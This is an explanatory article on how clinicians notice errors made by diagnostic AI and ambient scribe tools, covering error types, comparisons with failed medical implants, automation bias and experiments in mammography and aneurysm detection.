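# How clinicians notice when a diagnostic or documentation AI is wrong

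## What the tools produce and what counts as an error

Clinicians use two main kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Diagnostic AI analyzes an image, a signal such as a heart tracing, a patient's record or a typed description of a case, and gives a finding, a risk estimate or a diagnosis. An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to check and sign. Both make mistakes, and hospitals mostly rely on the clinician to catch them. Whether that works depends on what the clinician sees, when they see it, and what they can compare it with.

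Documentation and diagnostic AI are both common. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates that 73% of US hospitals used ambient documentation in 2025 and 55% used AI to help interpret images. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of responding US physicians used at least one AI tool in their practice, with 28% using one for notes, charts or billing codes and 17% for help with a diagnosis.

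### Marks, suggestions and drafts

Marks and scores on images have the longest history. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021) describes how one breast screening program, Transpara, works. The program first evens out differences between X-ray machines. Neural networks then search the images for specks of calcium and soft-tissue lesions. The program scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and marks every region above a threshold, which is 60 unless the user changes it. It also scores the whole examination from 1 to 10, based on the most suspicious region. Because users can change the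 threshold, the same region can be marked in one clinic but not in another.

Radiologists see these results at different stages of their work. Triage software, which has its own entry in the FDA's *Product Classification*, moves urgent scans up the queue before anyone has looked at them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. The program also gave the readers decision support.

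*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examines a program used at 12 German screening sites. The program tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, but it shows warnings only after the radiologist has read the images. If the radiologist finds a woman's mammograms unsuspicious and the program has rated them highly suspicious, an alert outlines the region, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. If the radiologist accepts, the case goes to a conference of at least three radiologists, who decide whether to call the woman back for more tests.

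A written diagnostic suggestion reaches the clinician much less formally. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) describes a second-year resident in an emergency department whose young patient has had several weeks of recurrent fevers, migrating joint pains and a recurring rash. The resident has never seen a similar case and asks a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that answers typed questions in prose. The model returns a list of possible diagnoses, a set of tests and some treatment options. Usually nobody else sees the answer. It takes effect when the resident orders a test or starts a drug, with no separate approval step. The answer also depends on what the resident typed, and the same question can produce a different answer the next time.

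An ambient scribe produces a draft. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. The software there drafts up to four sections of a note: the history, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The clinician picks the sections to use, edits them and signs. Several clinicians had seen drafts attribute information to the wrong person, including one that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. If nobody notices such an error, the next doctor to open the chart will read a false medical history.

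NHS England's joint letter with the medicines regulator, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), makes users responsible for reviewing, validating and approving such text before anyone relies on it for care. This review often happens late. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out that the draft may not exist until the consultation is over, so the clinician checks it from memory, perhaps after seeing several similar patients. Richwine and colleagues estimate that 42% of US hospitals used AI to draft replies to patients' online messages in 2025. These replies follow the same pattern of draft, edit and send, but the next reader is the patient.

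### False negatives and false positives

For a tool that answers yes or no, there are two ways of being wrong. A false negative is a result that reports nothing where disease is present. A false positive reports disease where there is none. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans, and 10 of the patients have the disease (the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy):

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
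|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reports disease | 9 | 99 (false positives) | 108 |
| Tool reports nothing | 1 (false negative) | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 891 of 990, also 90%. Lowering the threshold for flagging generally raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

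How often a flag or an all-clear is right also depends on how common the disease is. Because this disease is rare, only 9 of the 108 flags are right, or one in twelve, and the clinician has to dismiss the other 99 as false alarms. Of the 892 all-clears, 891 are right, so a clinician who double-checked them all would go through hundreds of correct results to find a single miss.

Filling in such a table requires knowing who really has the disease. The reference standard is the best available evidence of the truth, such as a biopsy, follow-up over time or, for a note, a recording of the visit. The choice of standard can change the count of errors. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) examines 46 cancers found between two rounds of screening. An AI model gave the screening images of 19 of them a low risk score, which counts as 19 false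 negatives if the standard is the later cancer diagnosis. Radiologists then reviewed those images and classed 12 of the 19 as true negatives, meaning that the images had been read correctly as normal. The model therefore missed at most 7 cancers if the standard is what the radiologists could see in the images.

### Errors in written text

A drafted note contains dozens of statements, and some can be wrong while the rest are correct, so researchers check each one against a source.

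A hallucination is content that nothing in the consultation or record supports. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), which concerns AI-written discharge instructions, defines it slightly more narrowly, as content that the source neither states nor implies. In a typical case from *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), a summary by GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, listed follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that the doctor's note never mentioned. Another summary contradicted its source by reporting a negative bedside examination as positive.

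An omission is relevant information that somebody said or recorded but that is missing from the AI-written text. Deciding what is relevant is difficult, since a good note leaves out most of what people say in a consultation. Clinicians in the interviews by Guo and colleagues often added back that a patient had denied a symptom, because the denial can be the reason to set aside a diagnosis, but another doctor might not consider it missing. Partly for this reason, published error rates for scribes are hard to compare. *Beyond human ears* (2025) notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others include omissions and clinical inconsistencies.

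Other drafts get every topic right but change the meaning. The most common worry is that a possible diagnosis becomes a definite one. "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive," one of the interviewed clinicians said. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with the final notes from 200 encounters and found clinicians correcting this kind of error, for example by changing "due to" to "likely due to". One draft referred to definitively confirming or ruling out atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and the clinician rewrote it to make clear that the patient had no confirmed diagnosis.

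An edit of this kind doesn't prove the draft was wrong, because the researchers had no audio to check the drafts against and clinicians have other reasons to hedge. One clinician they interviewed had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection.

Some rewordings are hard to classify even when the conversation is available to check. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026), a clinician asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician thought this was a very good rendering, but according to the paper, the phrase can imply a formal assessment that never took place.

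Treatment plans can go wrong in ways that none of these terms covers well. Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, had Meta's language model LLaMA 3.3 complete the plans in 20 eye-clinic notes, and rated 6 of the results unsafe. In one, the doctor had listed the patient for removal of a tube under general anaesthetic, but the model proposed a return visit in six months, which would look perfectly ordinary in a clinic note. Another plan was rated safe even though it made no sense, because it recommended "continuing" a laser procedure. This was a small test of an older model, but it shows why a simple split into safe and unsafe isn't enough to assess generated text.

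### How an error comes to light

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. It is a fault in how the clinician checks the output, and it can turn a software error into a clinician's error. The clinician stops looking too soon after a false negative, or acts on a false positive finding that they would not have made alone.

Agreement with a wrong output isn't enough to show automation bias. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the software also missed might have missed it anyway, so showing bias requires knowing what the radiologist would have decided without the software. Reading times are also hard to interpret. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert. They may have relied on the tag, or the tagged images may have been easier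 to read.

A wrong output comes to light when it conflicts with one of four things: the clinician's own judgement, the source (the image, recording or chart), a later finding, or a pattern across many patients. Unlike some broken implants, it has no visible damage to reveal the fault.

Of these, only conflict with the clinician's own judgement needs no further material. In Eisemann and colleagues' AI group, 8,032 examinations went to the radiologists' conference despite a "normal" tag, and 20 of these women turned out to have cancer. Some of the 20 may not be cases of a radiologist overruling the software, because for many women only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, and the reader who raised the suspicion may never have seen the tag. Clinicians' own judgement is a weaker check on written suggestions, because they tend to ask about the problems they know least about. Hunton and colleagues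 describe how a sense that something doesn't fit makes clinicians slow down and look harder, and they fear that a fluent, confident answer removes that sense before the question is settled.

A clinician can check an AI's mark on an image against the image itself, which stays on the screen, but the source for a note may be deleted. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells clinicians to check every note, but it also allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool. After that, the note can be checked only against the chart and people's memories. Omissions are then harder to notice than hallucinated sentences, which are at least on the page to question, because a reader has to remember or look up what should be there.

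A later finding may come from a biopsy, a blood test or the patient returning with worse symptoms. When clinicians act on a false positive, more tests follow, and these tend to reveal the error fairly soon. In the German study, radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of cancer. They rejected another 1,156, and a rejected alert does not by itself lead to any test that would show whether the radiologist was right. False negatives can take much longer to discover. In Sweden, women wait 18 or 24 months between screening rounds, depending on age, and a missed cancer may stay hidden that long.

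Some errors are invisible in any single case. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared two versions of one mammography program on the same kind of screening data. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the older one to 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screening rounds, the versions barely differed (44.5% and 45.0%). A radiologist reading one examination at a time could hardly have noticed either result. It is similarly hard to tell from single notes that an AI scribe makes more mistakes with some accents than with others. This is one reason why NHS England, in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, asks organisations to audit notes continually and to collect their own monitoring data, separately from the manufacturer's.

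## Why a wrong output is harder to notice than a failed implant

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the American system for reporting faulty medical devices to hardware such as stents and hip implants. The system depends on somebody noticing that a particular device has failed in a particular patient, which is easy when a hip implant breaks.

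*Catastrophic Failure of a Prosthetic Femoral Stem due to Component Malposition* (Pasquinelly, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) describes an 84-year-old man who felt a sudden pain in his left hip and could no longer walk. His leg had shortened and turned outwards, and an X-ray showed a complete break across the neck of his artificial hip, which was about seven years old. Surgeons replaced the hip, and the broken part went back to the manufacturer, which filed a report with the FDA. The surgeons had no doubt that the hip had failed, but having the part didn't settle why it broke. They think the components sat at a bad angle, so that the socket knocked against the neck for years, but they call this speculative, and nobody independently analysed the metal.

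A break in the leads that connect a pacemaker or defibrillator to the heart can be just as obvious. A chest X-ray can show the gap in the wire, according to *Navigating Complications in Cardiac Pacemakers*. *Early Experience with the Biotronik Protego ICD Lead* describes two broken defibrillator leads. One caused an abrupt rise in impedance, the electrical resistance that the device measures. The other led to 39 unnecessary shocks.

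Suppose instead that software reports a scan as normal and the patient has cancer. The patient feels nothing from the error, because a wrong report does not itself affect the body. If symptoms appear months later, they come from the cancer and would have appeared without the software too. A doctor can tell from them that the patient is ill, but they don't by themselves show that the software was wrong.

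In one of the incident reports that Babic and colleagues read, a computer analysis of blood flow to a patient's heart came back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, a CT scan showed that the earlier result had been a false negative, and the doctors made an urgent referral for cardiac catheterization. Even then, the company had to investigate to find the source of the error, which it attributed to one of its analysts rather than the software.

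A wrong output also looks like a correct one. A low mammography score looks the same whether or not there is a tumour in the breast, and a note with the wrong dose reads as smoothly as a note with the right one. A quick read would also miss two errors that Satheakeerthy and colleagues worry about: a plan that proposes a six-month review for a glaucoma patient who doesn't take treatment reliably and should come back in three months, and a plan that gives once-standard advice that is now out of date.

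A program that is right 96% of the time produces its wrong outputs by the same calculation, on the same computer, as its right ones, so an engineer who inspected it after an error would find it in working order. The error is a mismatch between the output and the patient, so clinicians have to learn more about the patient to find it.

### Implants that fail silently

This comparison overstates how noticeable implant failure is, because many implants fail without pain or an obvious break. In a metal-on-metal hip, a metal ball moving in a metal socket can shed particles that damage the surrounding tissue. *Silent soft tissue pathology is common with a modern metal-on-metal hip arthroplasty* (Wynn-Jones, Macnair and colleagues, 2011) reports MRI scans of 75 hips of one such model, the ASR, taken whether or not the patients had complaints. The scans showed reactions to metal debris in 27 hips,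 4 of them severe. Symptoms did not indicate which hips had reactions. On a questionnaire scored from 12 (best) to 60 (worst), hips with a reaction averaged 19 and those without averaged 23, a difference that could easily be chance. The patients with severe reactions were all satisfied with their hips. Ordinary X-rays don't show this kind of damage.

MRI could find the damage in one patient, but showing that the ASR was a bad product required comparing how often surgeons had to redo different implants. *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011) describes how the Australian joint registry did this. The registry first published concerns in 2006. In 2007 it classed the resurfacing version of the ASR as an outlier, because surgeons were redoing it at more than twice the rate of all other resurfacing implants combined. It did the same for the conventional hip replacement version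 in 2008. The manufacturer withdrew both from the Australian market in December 2009 and recalled them worldwide in August 2010, by which time about 93,000 people had received one. A surgeon who had redone one or two ASR hips could hardly have known the product was bad, since every type of hip implant sometimes needs redoing. *Metal-on-Metal Hip Arthroplasty* (2015) reports that about one in five metal-on-metal hips need redoing within 10 to 13 years, compared with under 4% within 10 years for hips with a plastic lining.

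When a saline breast implant ruptures, it deflates, and the woman sees the change within days. But most silicone implant ruptures cause no symptoms, according to the FDA's *Risks and Complications of Breast Implants*, and a doctor may not find them by examination. *Silicone breast implant rupture* (Hillard, Fowler and colleagues, 2017) cites a comparison in which physical examination detected only 30% of ruptures, and gives a figure of over 90% for MRI. *Ultrasound versus MRI for evaluation of silicone leakage from silicone breast implants* (2024) reports no correlation between rupture and local symptoms such as pain. Clinics therefore check for ruptures on a schedule. The schedule in *Implant Survival and Autologous Breast Augmentation in Rupture Management* (2026) starts MRI scans five to six years after the operation and repeats them every two years.

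Lead failures are not always as easy to notice as the 39 shocks suggest. *Trauma-induced complete pacemaker lead fracture 8 months prior to hospitalization* describes a woman who lived for eight months with a completely broken lead. Tsurugi, Koyama and colleagues (2021), in *Defibrillation failure with an electrical short circuit caused by internal insulation breach*, report a defibrillator that failed because of a hidden fault inside its lead. Lemmermöhle, Lackermair and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks in implantable cardioverter defibrillator*, reviewed 94 lead failures at a Munich hospital. Built-in alerts or remote monitoring had found 35 of them, and 3 of those 35 patients had received unnecessary shocks, compared with 16 of the other 59.

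Patients don't always feel an implant fail, but even a silent rupture is a physical change that a test of the implant can find in one woman, without any information about other women. A defibrillator can monitor its own lead because a break tends to change a quantity with a known normal range, though *Navigating Complications in Cardiac Pacemakers* warns that the reading is often normal when doctors first suspect a fault. A diagnosis has no equivalent test, so to check whether the software was right about a patient, somebody has to investigate the patient again. Scribes are a partial exception, since a person can compare the note with the recording for as long as the recording exists.

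The registry also counted an unmistakable event, a repeat hip operation, which has a date and a surgeon. A doctor who disregards a bad AI output just gets on with the case. Babic and colleagues imagine triage software so unhelpful that emergency physicians ignore it. The physicians would not think to report a malfunction, so neither the manufacturer nor the regulator would learn that the product was useless.

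Base rates also differ. Pasquinelly and colleagues cite a fracture rate of 0.04% to 0.05% for hip stems like the one that broke, so a fracture means something unusual has happened. Diagnostic software gives some wrong answers even when it is working normally, so one more is not in itself a sign of a defect.

### One probability and one patient

A wrong output is even harder to notice when it is a probability. Babic and colleagues suppose that a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. They argue that nobody can tell from this one patient whether the device malfunctioned. If it is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 patients given this figure will have the disease, and the device will have made no mistake about the other 20 or so.

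The fault appears only across a group of patients. In their example, the device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having the disease, but only 30 have it. If the device were well calibrated, about 80 would have it, and chance would seldom move that number by more than about 8 in either direction, so bad luck can't explain the result. Smaller faults take larger groups to detect. If the true share were 75%, 100 patients would often be too few to show the fault, and a clinician who had seen ten such patients could not notice it.

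Each healthy patient is still some evidence of a fault, because in the example 70% of the faulty device's patients are healthy, compared with 20% of a sound device's. This evidence adds up over many patients. A forecast close to certainty is easier to challenge. If a device gives a 99.9% chance of disease and the patient is healthy, that one case is reason enough to be suspicious. A plain yes or no can be shown to be wrong about one patient once a reference standard is available, but a single wrong answer is still poor evidence that the tool is defective, because no tool is always right.

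Other faults show only when someone compares patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, so it classes harmless moles as malignant more often in paler people. To notice the problem, a doctor would need at least two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way but got different results. A doctor who saw only one of them, or saw them months apart, would have no reason to make the comparison.

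*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Routine use had not revealed this. Sánchez explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge whether the predicted risks match outcomes across a population.

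### A thousand yes-or-no cases

In each case, clinicians can see only whether they agree with the tool. An invented example shows how well this reveals the tool's errors. Suppose 1,000 patients each either have a disease or don't. The tool misclassifies 40 of them. The clinician, judging alone, misclassifies 15%, and the two make their mistakes independently. The clinician therefore disagrees with the tool in 34 cases where the tool is wrong and 144 where it is right.

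| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 816 | 144 (they disagree) | 960 |
| Tool wrong | 34 (they disagree) | 6 | 40 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The clinician and the tool disagree in 178 cases, and the tool is wrong in only 34 of these (19%). In another 6 cases both are wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, they give the same wrong one, so these cases look the same as the 816 in which both are right.

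So when this clinician disagrees with the tool, the clinician is wrong four times out of five. A clinician who always defers to the tool makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases, compared with 150 from always overriding it, so one who tracked the results would learn to defer. But then all 40 of the tool's wrong outputs go through, including the 34 cases that the clinician had judged correctly.

Reviewing the disagreements can produce fewer errors than either policy, but only if the review gets more than 81% of the 178 cases right. The 6 shared errors would remain, so a less accurate review would not bring the total below 40. Thinking harder about the same image may not be enough, because the clinician's first answer was usually wrong in these cases. New evidence is more promising. An equally skilled colleague who read the images independently and settled each disagreement would be right in 85% of them,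 which would bring the total down to about 33.

Assuming that the tool and the clinician err independently is optimistic, because both are likely to struggle with faint lesions and unusual presentations. In the tomosynthesis study described earlier, radiologists looking back saw nothing wrong in most of the images that the AI had scored low. Suppose the clinician in the example still makes 150 errors, but 20 of them fall among the tool's 40. The number of disagreements drops to 150, which looks like an improvement, but the number of errors that nobody notices rises from 6 to 20. If the clinician were wrong about all 40, every disagreement would be the clinician's own mistake, and even a careful review of them all would reveal no fault in the tool.

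| | Tool wrong | They disagree | Tool at fault | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 96% right, independent errors | 40 | 178 | 34 (19%) | 6 |
| Tool 96% right, shared blind spots | 40 | 150 | 20 (13%) | 20 |
| Tool 99% right, independent errors | 10 | 157 | 8.5 (5%) | 1.5 |
| Tool 60% right, independent errors | 400 | 430 | 340 (79%) | 60 |

As the tool becomes more accurate, disagreement with it becomes a less reliable sign that it is wrong. At 99% accuracy there are still 157 disagreements, but the tool is at fault in only about one out of eighteen, and the clinician is mistaken in the rest. A clinician who has worked with such a tool for a year has therefore often disagreed with it and been wrong.

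A collapse in accuracy would be much easier to notice. If the tool fell to 60%, perhaps because a new scanner produced images unlike its training images, disagreements would rise from 178 to 430 per thousand cases, and the clinician would be right in most of them. Sánchez proposes, for similar reasons, that hospitals study disagreement rates as a safety signal, but notes that the idea still needs testing. The signal would work best for large failures. If the clinician errs in 15% of cases, every ten extra errors by the tool add only seven disagreements. A drop from 96% to 94% accuracy therefore adds 14 disagreements per thousand cases, which is about as much as the count ordinarily varies from one thousand to the next.

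The signal also depends on clinicians forming their own opinion and keeping it until the disagreement is recorded. If they deferred to the AI in two-thirds of the 430 disagreements, only about 143 would remain, fewer than the 178 that an accurate tool produces when the clinician judges independently. A department's disagreement rate could therefore fall while its software went badly wrong. Recording is also unreliable. In interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, radiologists said that colleagues often lack the time or motivation to click the button that registers whether they agree with the AI.

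### Why people stop looking

The clinician in the example judges every case alone and with steady attention. Research on automation, much of it from aviation, gives several reasons to doubt that real clinicians do. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, attribute automation bias to reduced effort: people who have an automated cue are less likely to look for other information or to work through all the information they have. *Black Box Warning* also cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs.

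This can happen through anchoring, in which a person who sees an answer before forming their own tends to start from it and adjust too little. Sánchez proposes a scale between clinicians who form hypotheses first and treat the output as one more piece of evidence, and clinicians who start from the output and defer to it when they disagree. No one has counted how many clinicians in practice fit either description.

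The earlier figures show why anchoring is hard to unlearn. If it makes the clinician switch to the tool's answer in half of the 178 disagreements, regardless of which answer is right, the clinician catches 17 wrong outputs instead of 34. But the clinician also avoids half of their 144 solo mistakes, so total errors fall from 150 to 95. Nothing in the daily work reveals that the clinician now misses half of the wrong outputs they used to catch.

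Anchoring on wrong advice may have little to do with whether the advice comes from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. Clinicians can also anchor on their own first idea, which would lead them to reject a correct suggestion. This may explain why access to GPT-4 helped physicians so little in a trial that Sánchez reviews, but the explanation has not been tested.

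Clinicians are reportedly most likely to stop searching when the machine advises that a case is normal, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), and a small eye-tracking study of breast-screening readers suggests the same. One likely reason is that a mark on an image shows the reader where to look and can be dismissed in seconds, whereas checking an all-clear means searching the whole image as if the software had never run. The same paper adds that a program may fail confidently. It may return a low risk of cancer for a kind of image it was not trained on, and a busy clinician who has come to trust it may look no further.

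How much being busy matters is less clear. The same article describes people as least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. But in the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), participants missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were wrong, and neither interruptions nor more complex tasks made any difference, though the researchers had expected both to matter. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, which is why people come to rely on them.

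People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe and colleagues found that misses in a visual search task rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that trained radiologists are susceptible too and that the effect has been hard to reduce. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in a thousand have cancer, so radiologists work near the low end of that range, where misses are more common, before any software is involved.

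Inattention may cause people to miss rare targets even in an image that stays on the screen. Older research on vigilance found that people miss rare signals, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that those signals came and went. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on, so a brief lapse in attention shouldn't cause a miss. However, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

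A good tool's errors are also rare targets. If the same effect applies to them, clinicians will miss a larger share of them as the tool improves. This is an inference, since people in the experiments searched for objects in a display, which differs from looking for a false sentence in a fluent note. The effect might even be stronger with notes, because the reader doesn't know in advance what the error looks like.

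The last reason is the effort that checking takes. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more in mammography and colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis partly because a doctor can quickly check a flagged spot by looking at it. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the time checking would take in the original example. If each check takes two minutes and always finds the truth, checking the 178 disagreements takes about six hours and catches 34 wrong outputs, about one every ten minutes. Catching the other 6 means checking the 822 cases in which the clinician and the tool agree. That takes another 27 hours, more than four and a half for each error, and almost all the outputs checked in that time will be correct.

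## Experiments with wrong results on images and heart sounds

In practice, clinicians often never learn which of a tool's outputs were wrong. Researchers running an experiment do know, because they plant the errors or pick cases in which a real program failed. They can then measure the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that clinicians correct or override. Many also measure how well the same clinicians do without the tool.

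### Wrong ratings and missing marks

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which was presented as the output of a new AI product but was actually simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table combines the percentages in Sánchez with the group sizes in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

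| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. A department that looked only at those cases would not have noticed that its junior radiologists relied on the suggestions much more than its senior ones.

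Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the gap between the figures for good and bad advice partly reflects how much the good advice helped radiologists. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, since two neighbouring categories can lead to similar care.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real mistakes made by a commercial program from the company Lunit. Ten readers from the English breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the program's marks on the images. Cameras tracked their eyes both times. The researchers picked the cases so that the program was wrong in nearly half. It had missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. In the rest it had correctly marked 26 cancers and correctly passed 6 healthy women.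 Pathology or three years of follow-up served as the reference standard.

For the cancers that the program had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it. The typical reader found 10 of these 14 cancers without the program and only five or six with it. For the false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader correctly cleared three of the 14 women without the program and five or six with it.

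The second result is odd because the readers recalled fewer of the healthy women when they could see the program's wrong marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, a normal mammogram on which the program placed three marks. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when they read without the program, but only two did when they saw its marks.

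One possible explanation is that the marks were reassuring. The program marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and the three marks in this case scored 35, 35 and 10. An earlier Swedish experiment with Lunit software used a threshold of 40, which matched the specificity of an average screening radiologist. By that standard, this woman's result would have been negative. A reader who sees that a suspicious patch scored 10 might well dismiss it.

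Another possibility is that the readers recalled fewer women in the second round, for whatever reason. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, and both happened. The round with AI always came second, so the design can't separate the effect of the program from the effect of seeing the cases again.

The eye-tracking results are harder to interpret than some of the coverage suggests. According to Taib and colleagues' abstract, readers using AI made fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) on the cancers that the program had missed (0.44 per second, compared with 0.47 without AI) and shorter ones on its false alarms (0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56). AuntMinnie instead reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, agrees with the abstract on this point but misprints the durations as 54 and 56 seconds.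 Hall also quotes the full paper's description of "a quicker, more superficial review" of the false alarms, so the abstract's version is almost certainly right.

These differences are small. Over a 30-second reading, 0.03 fewer fixations per second comes to about one fewer fixation. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data explained the mechanism behind the missed cancers, which seems too strong. Many readers probably looked at the right place and then decided against recalling the woman, unless the lost fixation was usually the one that would have landed on the tumour.

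The Swedish experiment offers better evidence of what happens when clinicians make a decision. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, after six weeks, with it. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and they discussed any that either had flagged. Counting both readings of each mammogram, the radiologists dropped 168 of their earlier flags when they had the AI's results and added only 6. Of the dropped flags, 57 were on women with cancer. After the discussions, the radiologists using AI missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed.

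The radiologists mostly dropped the flags they had been least sure about. Nearly all the dropped flags were in the lowest category of suspicion, and few were on mammograms with three or more different signs of cancer. The radiologists in the first position dropped 8% of their flags on calcifications, but 29% of those on architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance in the pattern of the tissue.

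A missing mark therefore seems to do harm both while the radiologist searches and when they decide. During the search, AI support appears to concentrate attention on the spots that the program marks. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues also tracked radiologists' eyes in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. The radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area with AI and 11.1% without, according to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography*, but they spent longer on the lesion itself (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). This helps when the program has marked the lesion, though the study found no evidence that overall sensitivity changed. But an unmarked cancer may lie in the part of the breast that gets less attention.

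When deciding, a radiologist can examine a wrong mark and refute it. If the program has missed a faint distortion that the radiologist noticed, there is no mark to refute, and the radiologist has only that distortion to weigh against a program that is usually right.

### When false alarms do mislead

Less experienced radiologists don't always dismiss a false mark from an AI program. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on brain scans of 20 patients. Each radiologist read every scan with and without a commercial AI program, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the program had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm)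 to 4 (certainly an aneurysm).

| Radiologists (3 in each group) | False marks rated "certainly no aneurysm", reading alone | Same places, reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with 6 to 12 months of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Only the residents' ratings changed by more than chance could easily explain. The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false marks, compared with 9 without the program. But the program raised their sensitivity from 69% to 100%, meaning they found every aneurysm. Many doctors would accept the extra scans of healthy people, since a missed aneurysm can kill.

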